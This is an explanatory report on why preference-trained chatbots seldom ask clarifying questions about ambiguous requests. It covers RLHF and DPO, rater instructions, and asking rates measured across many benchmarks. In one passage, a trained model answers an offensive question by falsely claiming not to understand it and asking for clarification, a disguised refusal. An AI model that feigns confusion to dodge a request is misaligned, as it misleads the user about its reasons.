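# Why preference-trained language models rarely ask clarifying questions

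## Ambiguous requests, clarifying questions and preference training

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer people's requests using a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting what comes next. Many requests are ambiguous, meaning they have two or more reasonable readings that call for different answers. People often ask what an ambiguous request means, but chatbots usually answer straight away. Researchers commonly attribute this tendency to a stage of training in which developers rely on judgments of single replies.

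*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) illustrates the problem with the question "Who is the highest paid football player?", which the researchers put to leading models on 21 May 2024. GPT-4 replied with 104 words about soccer, starting with Cristiano Ronaldo and Karim Benzema at around €200 million a year each. Claude 3 Sonnet also assumed soccer and named Kylian Mbappé. Gemini named Joe Burrow, a quarterback in the NFL, the American professional league, at $55 million. None of them asked which sport the user meant. The question also doesn't specify a year, and the two soccer replies gave figures for different years, 2024 and 2023.

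Some requests have only one reading but lack a detail the answer depends on. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to classify 600 queries from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. More than 23% lacked important information that would be difficult to answer well without. One user asked for places to park near 72nd St. Another wrote that a friend barely talked to them anymore and that they did not know why.

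### Ways of replying

A chatbot has roughly five options when a request is ambiguous. The wordings in this table are invented.

| Kind of reply | For the football question | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Silent guess | "Cristiano Ronaldo." | A user who meant the other sport gets a wrong answer and may not notice |
| Answer with the assumption stated | "Assuming you mean soccer, Cristiano Ronaldo." | A user who meant the other sport must ask again |
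| Answer to every reading | "In soccer, Cristiano Ronaldo; in the NFL, Joe Burrow." | The reply grows with the number of readings |
| Clarifying question | "Do you mean soccer or American football?" | The user must write another message before getting an answer |
| Refusal | "I can't answer that without more information." | The user gets no answer |

The silent guess, the stated assumption and the answer to every reading are all direct answers, since the user gets an answer at once. Real replies do not always fit one row. Gemini mentioned the NFL and Claude wrote "football (soccer)", so an attentive user could tell which sport each reply was about, though neither model presented its reading as an assumption. A reply can also answer and then ask what the user meant. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) lets such a reply count as both an answer and a clarifying question.

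Asking is not always the best choice. Herlihy and colleagues weigh a reply's usefulness against the effort it demands of the user. They separate replies with up to three questions ("clarify") from those with more ("interrogate"), which they think no sensible user would put up with. In their example, "Is my outfit appropriate for the event?", nobody could list an answer for every outfit and every event, so a short question is worth the user's effort. The football question has only two main readings, and a single sentence can cover both. Zhang and colleagues accept that a reply with several answers may suit a request with only a few possible readings. A low asking rate (the share of replies in which a model asks a clarifying question) is therefore a fault only when the model guesses, the guess is often wrong, and a question would have taken the user little effort to answer.

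### Clarifying questions and follow-up questions

A model asks a clarifying question before it commits to an answer, and the user's reply can change that answer. A follow-up question continues a conversation that both sides already understand. One common kind is the closing offer. For example, after answering a football question with "Ronaldo", a chatbot might add, "Would you like to see the rest of the top ten?" This offer doesn't help a user who meant American football.

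Researchers do not always distinguish clarifying questions from follow-up questions. Su and Cardie, for instance, use "follow-up question" in their survey of earlier work for questions that clarify what the user wants. Herlihy and colleagues define a direct response as one with no questions and a clarifying reply as one with at most three. Taken literally, this would make an answer clarifying even if its only question were a closing offer of more help. A study that counts all questions together can report frequent asking by a model that never checks what the user meant, so its figures are a poor measure of clarification unless the types are separated.

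### From base model to chatbot

Training begins with a base model, which learns only to predict text, much of it from the internet. Given the football question, a base model might answer it or continue with other quiz questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the further steps that turned the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT. Many later developers followed the same general steps.

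The next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example replies. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, known as labelers, and trained on their replies to roughly 13,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues asked the labelers to do their best to infer what the prompt's writer wanted, and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. A labeler who infers the intent and writes an answer gives the model an example of guessing, and a skipped prompt gives it no example. SFT could thus teach a model not to ask clarifying questions, even before anyone has compared two replies. This is an alternative to the explanation based on ratings.

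Preference tuning comes after SFT and uses judgments about which of two replies is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these judgments to train a reward model, which scores replies by predicting how raters would judge them. They then train the language model to write replies that score well.

### What a rater sees

Usually, a rater reads the conversation so far and two or more candidates for the next reply, then says which is better. The label therefore covers a single turn. OpenAI's labelers saw one prompt with four to nine replies. They scored each reply from 1 to 7 for overall quality, answered yes-or-no questions about it (such as whether it failed to follow the instruction), and then ranked all the replies. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs for training.

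Suppose one such screen shows the football question with three candidates: an answer about Ronaldo, an answer about Burrow, and "Do you mean soccer or American football?" A rater who thinks of soccer sees a good answer, a wrong answer and a reply that doesn't answer. The rater cannot respond to the clarifying question, so never sees the more relevant answer that might have followed. The rater also may not have written the prompt, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater's reading of a prompt could differ from its author's intent.

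Raters' instructions may favor asking clarifying questions. OpenAI's guidance for its final evaluations listed asking for clarification as helpful when an instruction is "too confusing". The same list includes the advice that the word football "shouldn't mean American football". The football question is clear to anyone who has only one sport in mind, and a labeler could take this advice as a reason to reward the soccer answer and to favor clarifying questions only for prompts that make little sense.

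Collecting preferences in longer conversations does not ensure that raters see where a clarifying question leads. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert notes that developers normally collect a preference only on the final prompt of a conversation. When raters do judge every reply, the conversation traditionally continues from the one they chose, so nobody sees where a rejected clarifying question would have led. Many teams now replace human raters with AI judges, and Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown. An AI judge that sees only the next reply also lacks information about how the conversation would continue.

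### From ratings to behavior

A reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Most use the Bradley-Terry model:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

Here a and b are two replies to the same request, r_a and r_b are their scores, P is the probability that a rater prefers a, and exp is the exponential function. If the scores are equal, P is 50%, and if a scores one point higher, P is about 73%. As Lambert points out, only the difference between the scores matters, because adding the same number to every score leaves P unchanged. Developers adapt a language model to output a single number, then adjust it until its scores make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

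Reward models are far from perfect at predicting raters' choices, partly because raters disagree. OpenAI's reward models predicted its training labelers' choices with about 72% accuracy, and the labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

In the last step of RLHF, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. In InstructGPT's training, each episode consisted of one prompt and one reply and ended with the score, so a clarifying question was scored without seeing whether it led to a better answer later.

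Developers also add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, usually the one that came out of SFT. Without it, the language model could wander into kinds of text on which the reward model's scores are unreliable. Training then aims for the highest value of the average score minus β times the drift, where drift is the average logarithm of the new probability of a reply divided by its old one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the solution, which earlier researchers had already derived:

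new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r/β)

The old probability is the chance that the starting model writes a given reply to a given request, and the new probability is that chance after ideal training. The reply's score is r, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the values are divided by their total so that the probabilities of all possible replies add up to one. A large β keeps the model close to the starting model, and a small β lets differences in score have more effect.

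Preference training can strongly amplify a mild preference. Suppose the starting model asks a clarifying question 20% of the time and answers directly 80% of the time, and raters prefer the direct answer in 60% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the direct answer then scores about 0.4 points higher. With β at 0.1, the value Zhang and colleagues used in their training runs, the odds of asking fall by a factor of about 58, and the asking rate drops from 20% to about 0.4%. With β at 1, it drops only to about 14%. These figures assume ideal training, with one score for all questions and another for all direct answers. Real training stops short of the ideal, and real scores vary from one reply to the next.

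By the same formula, if raters preferred the question 60% of the time, a β of 0.1 would raise the asking rate from 20% to about 94%. The method itself is not biased against questions, so the explanation depends on whether raters favor them. The formula also multiplies the old probability, so if a model almost never asks after SFT, questions must score much higher than the alternative before it asks often.

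Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the second formula. If ideal training sets the new probabilities from the scores, then a reply's score can be calculated from the change in its probability, apart from a constant that is the same for every reply to that request. The constant cancels when two replies are compared, because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their scores. Developers can therefore train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, raising the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model. In practice the two methods can still produce different results. Lambert notes that DPO sometimes lowers the probability of both replies in a pair, and that some researchers think this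 raises the probability of behavior the pairs never covered.

### The hypothesis in three links

Herlihy and colleagues conjecture that the fault lies in RLHF training for the value of the next reply, as a rater judges it, when the user wants the whole conversation to go well. They suggest that raters may find an attempted answer more helpful than a question, even when the attempt is wrong, and that raters seldom see conversations in which a question leads to a better answer. Zhang and colleagues also only "speculate" that single-turn labels are the cause, but they got more accurate answers by training models on labels given after one more exchange. Su and Cardie found clarifying questions in at most about 5% of replies to ambiguous questions. They also point to training that rewards what raters find helpful, but they tested only finished models.

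The conjecture breaks into three claims that researchers can check separately:

1. **Raters score questions lower.** When people see only the next reply to an ambiguous request, they prefer a direct answer to a clarifying question. A fair test needs requests that the raters themselves could recognize as ambiguous.
2. **Reward models learn this.** A reward model trained on such labels gives clarifying questions lower scores. It could also mark them down for another reason, such as their length, since raters often favor longer replies and clarifying questions tend to be short.
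3. **Tuning makes the model ask less.** The asking rate falls between the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from just before preference tuning and the one from just after it. If the rate was already close to zero after SFT, the cause lies earlier.

DPO uses no separate reward model, so researchers can test the second claim by comparing how much training changed the probabilities of a clarifying question and of a direct answer to the same request.

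## How often language models ask when a request is ambiguous

The hypothesis assumes that finished chatbots rarely ask what an ambiguous request means. Su and Cardie tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Qwen families on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset of short factual questions. Of these, 575 are labeled ambiguous and 425 clear. One of the ambiguous questions, "Who played Annie?", could refer to films from 1982, 1999 or 2014. Each ambiguous question comes with about four rewrites, each of which has only one reading.

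### Answering, judging and asking

Su and Cardie used the same questions in two tests, then analyzed the replies from the first. In the answering test, each model had to answer each question once from memory and once with passages from Wikipedia. In the judging test, it read a definition of ambiguity, labeled each question "AMBIGUOUS" or "UNAMBIGUOUS", and listed any competing readings. For the behavior analysis, another model, GPT-5 nano, classified each reply from the answering test as a refusal, a clarifying question or an answer.

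This table shows the results without the Wikipedia passages. The figures for clear questions that models called ambiguous are calculated from the accuracy scores that Su and Cardie report.

| Model | Ambiguous questions called ambiguous | Clear questions called ambiguous | Asking rate, ambiguous questions | Asking rate, clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
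| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

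Eight of the ten models flagged between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions in the judging test. In the answering test, seven of the ten asked for clarification on fewer than 1% of them, and the highest rate was 4.9%. Seven models gave an answer in more than 95% of their replies to ambiguous questions, and the lowest share was 86%, for Qwen2.5-7B.

Models asked clarifying questions even less often when given the Wikipedia passages. Claude 3.5 Haiku's asking rate on ambiguous questions fell to 2.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to 0.3%. The passages raised average accuracy on these questions from 46% to 55%, but they could not show which reading the user had in mind. They also made GPT-4o less likely to call a question ambiguous, both when that label was correct (from 80% to 62%) and when it was wrong (from 62% to 36%). Su and Cardie suspect that models treat supporting text as a sign that a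 question is answerable.

The labels are too inconsistent for differences of a few tenths of a percentage point to mean much. GPT-5 nano, which classified the replies, found an answer in 99.5% of GPT-4.1's replies to ambiguous questions, a clarifying question in 0.3% and no refusals. At least 99.2% of the replies should therefore count as only an answer, but GPT-5 nano put just 91.7% in that category. It is also unclear which Claude models were tested, because the main text names Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku while an appendix table lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

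### Whether the models know

Su and Cardie call this pattern "knowing but not showing". The 60–80% figures are weaker evidence of knowing than they appear, because most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B flagged 69.7% of the ambiguous questions and 68.2% of the clear ones, so its answers were almost useless for telling the two apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did best, each flagging ambiguous questions at a rate about 24 percentage points higher than clear ones.

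If GPT-4.1 asked a clarifying question every time it judged a question ambiguous, it would ask about 434 ambiguous questions and 220 clear ones in the set, so a third of its clarifying questions would be unnecessary by AmbigQA's labels. If Qwen2.5-14B did the same, 58% of its clarifying questions would concern ambiguous questions. Choosing questions at random would do about as well, since 57.5% of the set is ambiguous.

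Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. A question can have only one answer in the retrieved Wikipedia passages and still leave out a year or a country, so a model that calls it ambiguous is not clearly wrong. The rewritten questions offer a second check because each is meant to have only one reading. GPT-4.1 still called 52% of them ambiguous, and Qwen2.5-14B called 49% ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B's rate was about 20 percentage points lower than for the original ambiguous questions, so the added detail did affect its judgments.

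The two tests also set different tasks, since the judging test directs a model's attention to ambiguity and the answering test calls for an answer. Su and Cardie print the judging prompt but not the answering prompt, whose wording could matter a great deal. If it tells the model to answer, a model that does so is following instructions, whether or not it could have recognized the question as ambiguous.

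Even after these corrections, there is a gap between recognizing ambiguity and asking about it, at least for the better models. GPT-4.1 flagged about 434 ambiguous questions and asked about two. Even if only the 24-point difference counts as real recognition, it is far larger than the 0.3% asking rate. GPT-4.1 could therefore extract some information about ambiguity, but that information had almost no effect on its ordinary replies. The evidence for such unused information in Qwen2.5-14B is much weaker.

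*Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) suggests that a model can recognize a problem with a question and still answer it. The study tested models on impossible math and code questions, such as a request for the cotangent of −540°, and the models often answered them anyway. Yet impossible questions could be told apart from answerable ones, before the model began its answer, by a single pattern in its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Strengthening or weakening this pattern changed how often the models acknowledged the problem. The finding applies to ambiguous questions only by analogy, because they have several possible answers and impossible questions have none.

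Other models may fail to notice the ambiguity. *Ambig-DS* (2026) audited the working notes of data-science agents on ambiguous tasks. On one set of tasks, Gemini 3 Flash explicitly acknowledged the ambiguity in 64% of runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2% and GPT-5.4 Nano in none. A model may notice an ambiguity without writing it down, but such large differences make a single explanation for all models unlikely.

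### Rates for newer models

Su and Cardie's models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer measurements are a better guide to current chatbots. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4 asked for clarification on 5.1% of AmbigQA's ambiguous questions, and GLM-5, a Chinese model, on about 0.9%. GPT-5.4's rate is well above the 0.3% for GPT-4.1, though the two studies used different prompts and ways of classifying replies.

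Zhang, Bao and colleagues also built VagueBench, a benchmark based on 250 complete requests that people had sent to a commercial assistant. They made two vaguer versions of each request. In their example, the complete request is for a five-point summary of an article's economic implications. The "intent-vague" version keeps the five points and the focus on economics but replaces the summary with unspecified work on the article. The "fully vague" version is just "Help me work on this article".

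| Model | Asking rate, intent-vague requests | Asking rate, fully vague requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 2.0% |

A low rate of asking may be reasonable for the intent-vague requests, since a reader can often guess that someone who requests five points about an article wants a summary. Guessing is harder to defend for the fully vague requests, which keep only about 19% of the original information on average. GPT-5.4 asked more often when more information was missing, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not.

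Zhang, Bao and colleagues showed two human annotators each vague request alongside the complete one, and the annotators judged that at least 96% of the vague requests warranted a question. These judgments confirm that the deletions removed something important. But the annotators knew exactly what was missing, so their judgments don't show how often a person who saw only the vague request would ask.

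A prompt encouraging questions raised Qwen3.5-27B's asking rate to 38.4% on intent-vague requests and 47.2% on fully vague ones. Zhang, Bao and colleagues conclude that the model already has the ability and that training has suppressed it. But the prompt also raised the asking rate on complete requests from 1.6% to 42.8%, so the model asked more often without getting much better at deciding when to ask. This resembles the excess of "ambiguous" verdicts in Su and Cardie's judging test.

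After further training designed to reward useful questions, the model asked a clarifying question for 88.4% of intent-vague requests, 91.2% of fully vague ones and 5.2% of complete ones. The model can learn to tell vague requests from complete ones, at least when the requests are made vague in the way the researchers chose. On AmbigQA, which the training did not cover, the asking rate rose from 1.1% to only 16.3%.

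Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 ambiguous questions, database requests and chart requests without hinting that anything was unclear. Here too, both models usually attempted an answer in the first turn.

A newer model can ask less often than its predecessor. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), models received instructions to place pieces, and some instructions left it unclear which piece the speaker meant. When the pieces appeared as text, GPT-5 asked for clarification in 23.8% of turns, GPT-5.5 in 8.8% and GPT-4.1 in 1.6%. All three held back and asked more often when their stated beliefs were spread over more pieces, so uncertainty affected their behavior to some degree. However, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 asked too rarely to show that they reliably asked at the right times.

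These measurements do not cover the flagship models from the second half of 2026. OpenAI describes one of them, GPT-6 Astra, as filling routine gaps from context and asking focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. If this is accurate, the newest rates above may already understate how often OpenAI's models ask, but a developer's description can't replace a measured rate.

### Real conversations

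Test questions may not resemble what people type. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 55,344 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI models, and 13,100 from Microsoft's Bing Chat. It compared them with 490 dialogues from MultiWOZ, in which one person played the assistant for another. GPT-4o mini labeled the purpose of each turn.

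Shaikh and colleagues report that language models were a third as likely as humans to initiate clarification. The figure comes from the chatbot logs, where assistants clarified in 2% of their turns and human users in 6%, so it compares people making requests with models answering them. The logs do not show that people in the assistant's role clarify more often than chatbots do, and the human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in 2% of their turns. A closer comparison would have models and people reply at the same points in a conversation, as earlier work did with tutors and emotional supporters.

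The comparison may also leave out some clarifying questions. Shaikh and colleagues define a follow-up as a question that seeks additional information, which may include questions about missing details, and this report counts those as clarifying questions. Chatbot users asked about 16 times as many follow-ups as the chatbots did, while MultiWOZ users asked only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. Part of this difference could be clarifying questions that the chatbots failed to ask. The researchers at first disagreed about how to separate follow-ups from clarifications. GPT-4o mini's labels for clarifications scored 0.67 on F1, a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms and equals 1 for perfect labeling, in a test that contained only seven clarifications.

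Users' behavior after a reply suggests that chatbots often fail to give them what they wanted. Corrections and rephrased requests made up 23% of users' turns in the chatbot logs and 7% in MultiWOZ. In WildChat, 10.7% of sessions restarted a task from the previous half hour. Chatbots also gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. Some of this excess could be a substitute for asking, since a longer answer may cover several readings of the request.

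Shaikh and colleagues then built a benchmark, RIFTS, from opening messages in WildChat. They trained a model to predict which messages would lead the user to correct the chatbot or clear up confusion, and treated those messages as ones that called for a clarifying question. On average, seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked one in response to 2% of the messages likely to lead to a correction and 3% of those likely to lead to confusion. The highest rate was 8.2%, for OpenAI's o3-mini.

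The benchmark identifies only roughly when a model should ask. The predictor scored 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The benchmark counts "What causes tailbone pain?" as needing clarification, though a list of common causes would be a sensible reply. The asking rates are informative about these older models, but many of the direct answers may not have been mistakes.

### Deep research agents

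A wrong guess wastes more of the user's time when the answer is a long report. Deep research agents search the web, read documents and write reports with citations, so a user may discover a misunderstanding only after waiting for the report and reading it. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested how three such agents handle underspecified tasks.

The study first collected requests that three junior researchers had revised after an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final request included information missing from the first. This was most often the scope of the question, such as a period or population, followed by technical terms and preferences about the answer. The study then removed or blurred the same kinds of information in requests from three existing benchmarks.

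GPT-5.4 mini sorted the agents' responses into three groups: "Ask", "Assume" for stating an assumption and then answering, and "Unaware" for showing no sign of noticing the ambiguity. Its labels agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 192 responses (kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement). The ranges below cover the three benchmarks, for requests from which the researchers had removed every applicable kind of information.

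| Agent | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

GPT-5.4 asked clarifying questions far more often than the two agents trained specifically for deep research, but it asked in at most 1.7% of cases when only the scope was missing. Wen and colleagues do not report how often the agents asked about complete requests, so we cannot tell how well they limited their questions to incomplete ones.

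On one benchmark, GPT-5.4's score for meeting the original request fell from 0.61 to 0.22 when requests were missing information. The accuracy of its citations did not change significantly, so a report could be well sourced and still answer the wrong question. In one case, a request about treating bleeding after a tonsillectomy omitted the operation, and DR Tulu's report shifted toward bleeding in the lungs.

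Stating an assumption did not reliably prevent the loss of quality. In three of the four types of underspecified request, reports with stated assumptions lost more quality than reports from agents that seemed unaware of the ambiguity. The assumptions may not have caused the loss. Wen and colleagues note that agents may recognize ambiguity mainly when the gap is severe, while milder gaps are easier to fill by guessing.

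### Counting the cost of questions

A high asking rate can also be a fault, and most of the studies above give no credit for a good guess. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, score the whole dialogue instead. Their benchmark, RegretBench, gives a model an ambiguous request and a simulated user with one intended reading. The model may ask up to five questions before it answers. Its score is:

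reward = success − cost − penalties

The model gets a success score of 1 if it settles on the intended reading and 0 otherwise. A length penalty grows with the amount of text it writes. It also loses points for asking questions that cannot separate the possible readings, asking questions after the meaning is clear, and failing to stop, among other problems.

Regret is the difference between the model's reward and that of a reference planner, a program that chooses questions using the benchmark's own list of readings. To make requests comparable, the researchers divide it by the planner's advantage over the best immediate answer. A normalized regret of 0 matches the planner, 1 is no better than answering at once, and anything above 1 is worse. These are some of the results for factual questions with a cooperative user:

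| Model | Success | Questions per dialogue | Reward | Normalized regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2-V2 | 39.1% | 0.002 | 0.27 | 1.02 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

K2-V2 almost never asked and usually guessed wrong. Llama 4 Scout succeeded as often as GPT-4.1 but asked nearly twice as many questions, which removed most of the benefit under this scoring. K2-Think V2's very low reward is due more to the length of its output than to the number of questions it asked. The scoring deducted about 11 times as much per question from K2-Think V2 as from Llama 4 Scout, but a user may not mind long output if the question itself is short.

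GPT-4.1 asked about 0.3% of ambiguous questions in Su and Cardie's test but averaged 1.2 questions per dialogue in Ta and colleagues' test. Ta and colleagues kept only requests whose wording made the ambiguity apparent. They dropped "What is Neymar known for?" because one person dominates the name, and kept "What did Bernoulli discover?" because several scientists share it. In their sample prompts, the model also has to choose between "ASK" and "ANSWER", which makes asking an obvious option. A near-zero asking rate in an ordinary chat is therefore a default that the setting can change, and does not show that the model is unable to ask.

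RegretBench contains no clear requests, so it cannot detect a model that asks questions about every request. It also measures redundant and irrelevant questions, which become common when a prompt simply tells a model to ask. When Dutta and colleagues instructed GPT-5.4 to ask whenever it detected ambiguity in AmbigQA questions, wrong assumptions fell from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, but repeated questions rose from 0.12 to 1.83. Conversations more than doubled in length, and final accuracy fell from 63% to 60%. A more careful prompt, based on mistakes in earlier conversations, raised the share of conversations with no wrong assumptions or wasted questions from 32% to 39%.

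## What human raters and reward models prefer

The hypothesis starts from the claim that raters who see only the next reply prefer a direct answer over a clarifying question. If the written rules that companies give raters were against asking, they would explain the low asking rates without any rater bias. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules that give some credit for asking, but these rules still leave raters wide discretion to prefer an answer.

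### What raters are told

Ouyang and colleagues published part of the instructions that OpenAI's labelers used in InstructGPT's final evaluations. OpenAI's examples of helpful behavior included both asking for clarification of confusing instructions and "answering the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it". A labeler can apply the rule about mis-asked questions only by deciding what the user meant. OpenAI also wanted models to avoid assuming extra context. For example, a model asked for a polite reply to an email should not make up the excuse "I can't make it this time". If a model guessed what an ambiguous question meant, a labeler could use the rule about mis-asked questions to defend the guess or the rule about extra context to reject it.

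When labelers produced the training data, OpenAI had them put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. It reversed that order for the final evaluations. Under the training order, a guess that looks helpful is penalized less for possibly being wrong.

Anthropic gave more explicit credit for asking. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) reproduces the company's instructions to crowdworkers, who chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. Workers had to judge whether a reply reasonably attempted either to help directly or "to converse with me to elicit information" that would make it easier to help later. A clarifying question such as "Do you mean soccer or American football?" fits the second description.

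Anthropic also warned workers about needless questions. In one example, a cat owner who has just got a dog asks how to introduce the two. One sample reply calls the pets cute and asks for a more detailed description. Anthropic called this friendly but indirect, since the assistant could begin to help without the description. In another example, a user asks the cost of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta without giving an exact date. Anthropic condemned a reply that invented a price of $317 and praised one that admitted having no live information and estimated a few hundred dollars. None of the three sample replies asked for the date, though the date would have been little use to a model that could not look up prices.

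It is unclear how closely the workers followed these instructions. Anthropic largely let them use their own intuitions, and its researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time. Anthropic also discarded comparisons in which a worker expressed the weakest available preference, so the reward model was not trained on pairs where a worker found a question and an answer almost equally helpful.

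Raters for two later public datasets worked from rules about correctness and following instructions. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) required them to call a reply "much better" if it followed all instructions and the other did not. Read literally, this rule counts against a clarifying question, which has not yet done what the user asked. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) required raters to choose the shorter of two answers that were otherwise tied. This could help a shorter clarifying question, but only if the rater already considered it as good as the answer.

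### What companies ask of finished models

Companies also publish guidelines for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, from 2024, listed "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among the default behaviors. In 2025 OpenAI changed this to "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

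In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) connected asking with the risk of a harmful mistake, such as deleting all of a user's files when told to "clean up my desktop." OpenAI wants the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask when appropriate, but it does not want constant questions. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects models that act as agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects.

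Anthropic has explicitly told Claude to try answering before it asks questions. Anthropic's *System prompts* reproduces the text that the company places before conversations in its Claude apps. In a September 2025 copy, Anthropic has Claude first attempt an answer to "the user's query, even if ambiguous", and only then ask what the user meant. elvec1o's comparison of prompt versions in *Claude Opus 4.7* shows that the instruction remained in April 2026, with "person" in place of "user".

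This instruction could keep the asking rate low in the Claude apps regardless of what raters prefer. It is a poor explanation for low rates in research, because researchers usually use Claude through the API, which does not include the apps' prompt. Anthropic may also have trained Claude toward the same behavior, but the prompt alone does not establish that.

### Why a rater may still mark a question down

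Raters who judge a stranger's request, as OpenAI's labelers did, can follow all the published rules and still choose the direct answer, because they have no intended meaning of their own to clarify. Suppose 70% of raters and 70% of users take "football" to mean soccer, and raters compare an answer about soccer with a clarifying question. If they choose the answer when it matches their reading and the question when it doesn't, the answer wins 70% of the comparisons. Yet 30% of users would get an answer about the wrong sport, while the question would let everyone get the right one after sending a short message. The labels reflect how common each reading is but not how much a wrong guess would inconvenience the user, so the answer would win by the same margin whether the mistake wasted five seconds or an afternoon.

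Anthropic's procedure removes part of this problem. The workers wrote their own requests, so they knew what they meant. They also continued the conversation from whichever reply they chose, so a worker who chose a clarifying question could answer it. But they had to choose before seeing what the question would lead to, so the preference is still a single-turn label.

Workers who wrote the request know what they meant, which can also lead them to prefer an answer to a question. They can see at once when a guess is correct, and a question then looks like a waste of time, though it should look better than a wrong guess. Their labels should therefore depend on how often the model guesses correctly, which makes them more informative than a stranger's labels. However, Anthropic invited workers to bring up any task or topic, and someone who invents a request for the exercise may have no missing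 detail to supply.

Raters may also see requests for clarification that are really refusals. In one example from Bai and colleagues, a user asked their trained model, "How do we get rid of homeless people?" The model apologized, wrote that it did not understand the question, and asked the user to clarify. The question is offensive but not hard to understand. If raters often see replies like this, they might treat even a sensible clarifying question as a way of avoiding the task. Nobody seems to have tested this.

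### When people judge the whole exchange

One human preference test seems at first to contradict the hypothesis. In *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (Lee et al., 2023), three judges per question compared two ways of handling 100 ambiguous questions from AmbigNQ, the data behind AmbigQA. The user either answers a clarifying question and then gets a single answer that fits, or immediately gets a list of answers to every reading. Judges could also call the two equal.

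A majority of the three judges chose the clarifying question for 59 of the 100 questions and the list for 33. The other eight had no majority. If people had no overall preference and each question were independent, a split at least as uneven as 59 to 33 would occur about 1% of the time. Many of the majorities were narrow, though. All three judges chose the clarifying question in 23 cases and the list in five.

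People who chose the clarifying question said it was easy to use, brief and interactive, and gave clear guidance. Those who chose the list found it clearer and more specific. Length seems to have mattered, because judges unanimously preferred the list only when a question had three readings or fewer. Lee and colleagues' clarifying questions also named the options, so the user only had to pick one, as in "Which version: the 2002 film, the book, or the musical?"

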